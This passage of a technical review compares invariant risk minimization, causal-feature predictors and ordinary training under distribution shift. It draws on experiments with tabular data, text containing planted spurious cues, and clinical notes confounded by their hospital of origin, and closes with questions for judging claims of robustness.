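In theory, causal predictors have the lowest worst-case error when interventions can be arbitrarily large, but this guarantee doesn't extend to mild shifts. In case 2, X₂ has to shift by more than about 1.41 before X₁ alone becomes the better predictor, and Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features predicted better only under a strong shift. They suggest a simple reason why using all the features works so well on tabular data. If environments are reweighted versions of each other, and the weights depend only on the features, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This condition fails in Colored MNIST, where the environments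 differ in how often colour and label go together.

Two papers defend causal prediction. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether the causal features had a stable relation to the label before using them. Several of these features did not. On this account, the experiments show that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these data, and models using all the features benefited from non-causal features that happened to be stable. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) finds that causal constraints can improve predictions when the correlations among the features change.

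The objection is fair, but anyone who raises it concedes the practical point. Nastl and Hardt themselves say that their findings don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They compare this with a case from social science, in which smaller classes helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California. And someone about to use a model in a new place can't check stability there without data from that place.

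A more important limitation of the experiments is that the conservative lists of causal features were often very short, while the guarantee for causal predictors requires all the direct causes of the label. For two tasks about intensive care, the lists contained five of 7,491 features. In seven of the 16 tasks, the models with causal features did little more than predict the most common label, so they are weak evidence about whether causal relations are stable. The wider lists are a better test, but models using them still didn't beat models using all the features. Nastl and Hardt conclude that "the burden of proof is on proponents of causal techniques", who should supply real data sets where these techniques succeed. They suggest two candidates from medicine, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinic's information system.

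### Text with planted shortcuts

The experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues are the clearest recent success for IRM, and they show what kind of evidence is still easy to obtain. The team used book reviews (helpful or not), news articles (four topics) and film descriptions (thriller or romance), with between 87,000 and 128,000 texts in each collection. They created a misleading cue in three ways:

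- **An effect of the label.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the". The inserted word matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test. They also gave 20% of the training texts a wrong label, so that the real content would not dominate.
- **A hidden common cause.** A random coin influenced the label, and the cue copied the coin with an error rate of 1% in one environment, 10% in the other and 100% in the test.
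- **Selection.** They kept mostly texts in which some existing feature agreed with the label, 70% in one environment and 90% in the other, and tested only on texts in which it disagreed.

Each cell gives the test accuracy in percent, for ERM and then for IRMv1.

| Origin of the cue | Book reviews | News | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
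| Hidden common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRMv1 did best in every comparison, but the team deliberately varied the cues to give IRM a difference to use. The results therefore confirm that IRM can discard a cue whose strength varies, but leave open whether real sources of text vary in a way that IRM can use. According to the paper, IRM also did better in the language-inference study by Dranker and colleagues when the researchers built the environments to differ in a known bias.

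The gains also depended on how many labels were wrong. In the search for λ on news articles, where the label caused the cue, ERM scored 80.7% without wrong labels and IRMv1 at λ = 100 scored 73.3%. With 25% wrong labels, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRMv1 reached 80.5%. Wrong labels make the real content less predictive of the label than the cue is, so ERM relies on the cue instead.

The same search casts doubt on the middle row of the table. The paper's text says that every version of IRMv1 beat ERM, but for cues with a hidden common cause, ERM did better in its figures in all 12 combinations of data set and label noise. For news with 20% wrong labels, ERM scored 81.4% and the best IRMv1 setting scored 78.3%. The search averaged over several cue strengths, which may explain some of the conflict with the main results. Until someone resolves this conflict, the other two rows are better evidence.

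The experiment with biographies comes closer to natural data because the cue was already in the texts, although the team resampled them to vary the cue's strength. For attorney and paralegal, the hardest pair of professions, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

### When the source of the data is the confounder

IRM uses each data source to learn what is stable, but the source itself can mislead the model. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* gives the example of a model that detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two hospitals. One hospital deliberately collected notes from patients likely to have the problem, so the model can learn to recognise that hospital's abbreviations and predict substance abuse from them. If the hospital later sends notes from all its patients, the abbreviations stay the same and the predictions go wrong. The source is a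 confounder here because it influences both the text and the label.

The toolkit resamples real data to set the strength of this link. In the main experiment, about 80% of the training texts from one source and about 20% from the other had a positive label. The test data reversed these percentages but kept the overall share of positive labels the same. The team tried 16 random settings for each method and selected one by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the reversed test data, in percent.

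| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| IRM | 85 | 40 | 51 | 59 |
| Repeating texts from rare combinations | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Discarding texts from common combinations | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

IRM's lead over ERM is within the variation between runs. The simplest remedy, which throws away data until source and label are unrelated, did best. Using the test data to choose when to stop training didn't make ERM robust, because its accuracy in the reversed test never approached its ordinary accuracy during training.

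IRM may have a specific handicap here. Suppose a word occurs in 75% of positive notes and 25% of negative ones at both hospitals. At the hospital where 20% of notes are positive, 43% of notes with that word are positive. At the hospital where 80% are positive, the figure is 92%. If the two hospitals are the environments, the word fails IRM's test, even though its frequency within each label is the same at both. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the label frequencies equal in their film data to avoid this problem. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* aims for a different kind of invariance, in which predictions for notes with the same label have the same distribution at both hospitals.

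The toolkit's most useful advice is to run a stress test before using a model. The team varied the link between source and label from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a straight line relating accuracy to the strength of the link explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in accuracy on the three data sets. Accuracy on data like the training set was a poor guide to accuracy when the link changed. Much of this follows from arithmetic. If a model is right on 90% of the notes that fit their hospital's usual pattern and on 50% of the others, its accuracy is 82% when four in five notes fit and 58% when one in five does. One can plot accuracy against the strength of the link for any model from its accuracy in each combination of source and label, provided that the notes within each combination stay the same.

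*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem caused by how patients are enrolled. A memory clinic, for example, may enrol older patients with Alzheimer's disease and younger people without it, so that brain scans and memory tests reflect age as well as disease. The method estimates how enrolment changes the data and removes that effect from the evidence of disease. The researchers measure success by the probability that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case. In two simulations that reversed the enrolment pattern, the correction raised this probability from 0.043 to 0.883 and from 0.265 to 0.825. On real intensive-care records, with training on one database and testing on another, the full method beat a comparable ERM model by 0.036 and 0.035. As with IRM, the large gains come from reversals that the researchers constructed.

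### Questions to ask about a claim

A claim that a model is robust to spurious correlations is hard to judge from its test accuracy alone. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. **Which correlates varied in training, and by how much?** Ask for the correlation of each suspected feature with the label in every training environment. If the researchers created the variation, the result shows what the method does when it has such variation, and somebody still has to find it in real data. If a feature did not vary, a gain over ERM needs another explanation. Zhou and colleagues saw IRM lead ERM by seven points with environments that were identical by design.

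2. **How did the researchers choose the model?** Look for the source of the validation data, the number of settings each method got, and whether the stopping point came from the same search. Results tuned on the test environment show that a good model exists somewhere in the search. They don't show that a user without test data would find it.

3. **Does the test reverse a correlate that training held fixed?** Most tests, including Colored MNIST and the planted cues in text, reverse a feature whose strength had already varied in training. They check whether IRM uses the differences it has. Only the reversal of an unvaried correlate tests the faithfulness assumption, and IRM should be expected to fail it. If a method passes, find out what extra information it used, such as group labels, edited images or a built-in preference for one kind of feature.

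4. **What does a tuned ERM baseline score?** It should have the same network, pretraining and data augmentation, and as many tries at its settings. Grunenwald and colleagues, for instance, tried four values of λ for IRMv1, a search that had no counterpart for ERM. If the suspected feature has labels, ERM on rebalanced data belongs in the comparison too, since in the toolkit's experiments it beat every specialised method on average.
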